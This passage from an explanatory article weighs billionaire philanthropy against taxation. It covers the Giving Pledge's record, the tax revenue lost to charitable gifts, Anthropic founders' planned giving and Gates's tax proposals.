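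Spending much faster would be difficult. Kumar Garg runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, and he told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Many Anthropic employees will probably put shares into *donor-advised funds*, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. These funds have no minimum yearly payout, so donated money may take years to reach a charity.

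### Whether Giving Pledge signatories keep their word

An earlier generation of donors has a longer record. In 2010 Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) checked what the American signatories had done.

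Of the 57 individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had already given away half their wealth. The combined wealth of the 32 who were still billionaires, including the Arnolds, had grown 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, whatever year they signed, 8 had kept the promise, although some estates were still unsettled. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole fortune while alive.

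The result for living signatories is too harsh, because they have until death to keep their promise and rising share prices can lower their score. Collins and colleagues divide gifts by gifts plus current wealth. If someone with $10 billion gives away $5 billion and the other $5 billion then grows to $20 billion, their score falls from 50% to 20% because they have more left to give, even though they are no less generous.

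The record of signers who have died is a better test, and 8 out of 22 is poor. It looks better next to the estate tax, which has taken only about 7% of the fortunes of unmarried people on the Forbes 400 who died. But people who publicly promise to give are presumably more generous than average, and only about 13% of American billionaires have signed. Still, signing isn't a reliable guide to generosity. Fortune (2026) cites Forbes estimates that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth and Buffett 30%, though Buffett has given more in dollars.

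Collins and colleagues also complain that about 80% of the original signatories' $206 billion in gifts went to private foundations instead of directly to working charities. This matters less when a foundation spends quickly. In 2023 the foundations of the living original signatories paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, well above the legal minimum, and the Gates Foundation plans to spend all of its assets.

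Their employer, the progressive think tank Institute for Policy Studies, opposes policies that let people become so rich. But Collins said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) that he doesn't want to shut the pledge down.

### Who chooses, and how much tax the public loses

A government that relied on donors would also have to accept their priorities. Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich Americans who want higher taxes on the rich, acknowledges in *Philanthropy can't save the world. Taxes can* that Gates has done a lot of good, including helping to vaccinate 2.5 billion children against polio. But it questions whether polio was the most urgent problem for the people he helped, and argues that communities should decide democratically which problems come first. It also cites an estimate that only a fifth of what rich Americans donate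 reaches the poor.

Giving away shares does not always mean giving up power over a company. Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should give away "both their wealth and their power", as NDTV reported. But under Anthropic's rules, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders cast their joint 50.1% of the votes. A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, which limits what the founders can do with those votes.

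Gates would have governments tax first and pay for the safety net, which answers part of this criticism. Voters would then decide who gets help after losing a job, and donors would decide only how to use the money they have left after tax. That amount depends on the tax rate, which Gates did not specify in November. The 62% he suggested for himself in 2024 would have left him $62 billion of his $163 billion, while a one-time tax of 5% would have left him $155 billion.

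The other complaint is that gifts reduce taxes. Suppose an executive owns $100 million of shares that cost almost nothing. If the executive sold them, they would owe $23.8 million in tax on the gain. Giving them to charity avoids that tax, and a deduction worth up to 35% of the gift can save another $35 million over several years if the executive has enough other income. In that case, the public loses almost $59 million in tax on a $100 million gift.

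Collins and colleagues also count the estate tax, and calculate that if the living original signatories who are still billionaires fulfilled their pledges now, charities would receive $367 billion and the Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion. They call their method conservative, but the loss would probably be much smaller, because the government taxes these fortunes so lightly anyway. A founder with a $1 salary has almost no income to deduct the gift from. If the founder would otherwise have kept the shares until death, the government would never have taxed the gain and would have collected little estate tax.

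If Gates got the new taxes he wants, charitable gifts would cost the government more revenue. For example, a founder with $30 billion would owe $1.5 billion a year under a 5% wealth tax. The founder could cut that to $1 billion by first moving $10 billion into a family foundation, and could still influence how the foundation spends its money. Gates wants people to pay the tax before they give, which would require Congress to stop gifts from reducing the new tax. He has not said whether it should.

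### What donors can do that taxes may not

The best argument on the other side is that donors sometimes spend money better than governments do. A foundation can fund a vaccine for 20 years without worrying about an election, and can take risks that would embarrass a minister if they failed. Fortune reports that the Gates Foundation played a central part in fighting tuberculosis, and the United Nations estimates that global efforts against the disease have saved 79 million lives since 2000. This suggests that private money can be very effective when it supports research or fills gaps in public programmes. Governments and health workers also did much of the work, so the figure doesn't show that donors could have managed without them.

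Donors can also help people who have no vote in the countries where billionaires pay tax. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that AI wealth offers "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July. GiveWell looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and estimates that the best of them save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, the Gates Foundation could save one child with the money it would need to give six displaced Americans $900 each for a year. Few donors are this selective, and only about 5% of American giving in 2025 went to international causes.

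Taxing a fortune before its owner gives it away can leave less for people in poor countries. Gates's 62% tax on his own fortune would have raised about $101 billion, half of what his foundation plans to spend before it closes. The same money would pay for US Social Security for 23 days. Anyone who cares as much about people in poor countries as about Americans might reasonably prefer Gates to keep the money and give it away.

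That is a good reason to let Gates give, but a weak one for exempting billionaires in general, since most have made no such promise. Even if rich people avoided most of Sanders's wealth tax, and it raised only $160 billion a year, it would bring in about 18 times the Gates Foundation's budget. Congress could spend part of the money abroad, though the deep cuts to American foreign aid in 2025 make that hard to count on. It could also let gifts to the most effective overseas charities reduce the new tax, but donors would then decide how to spend money that would otherwise have gone to the safety net.
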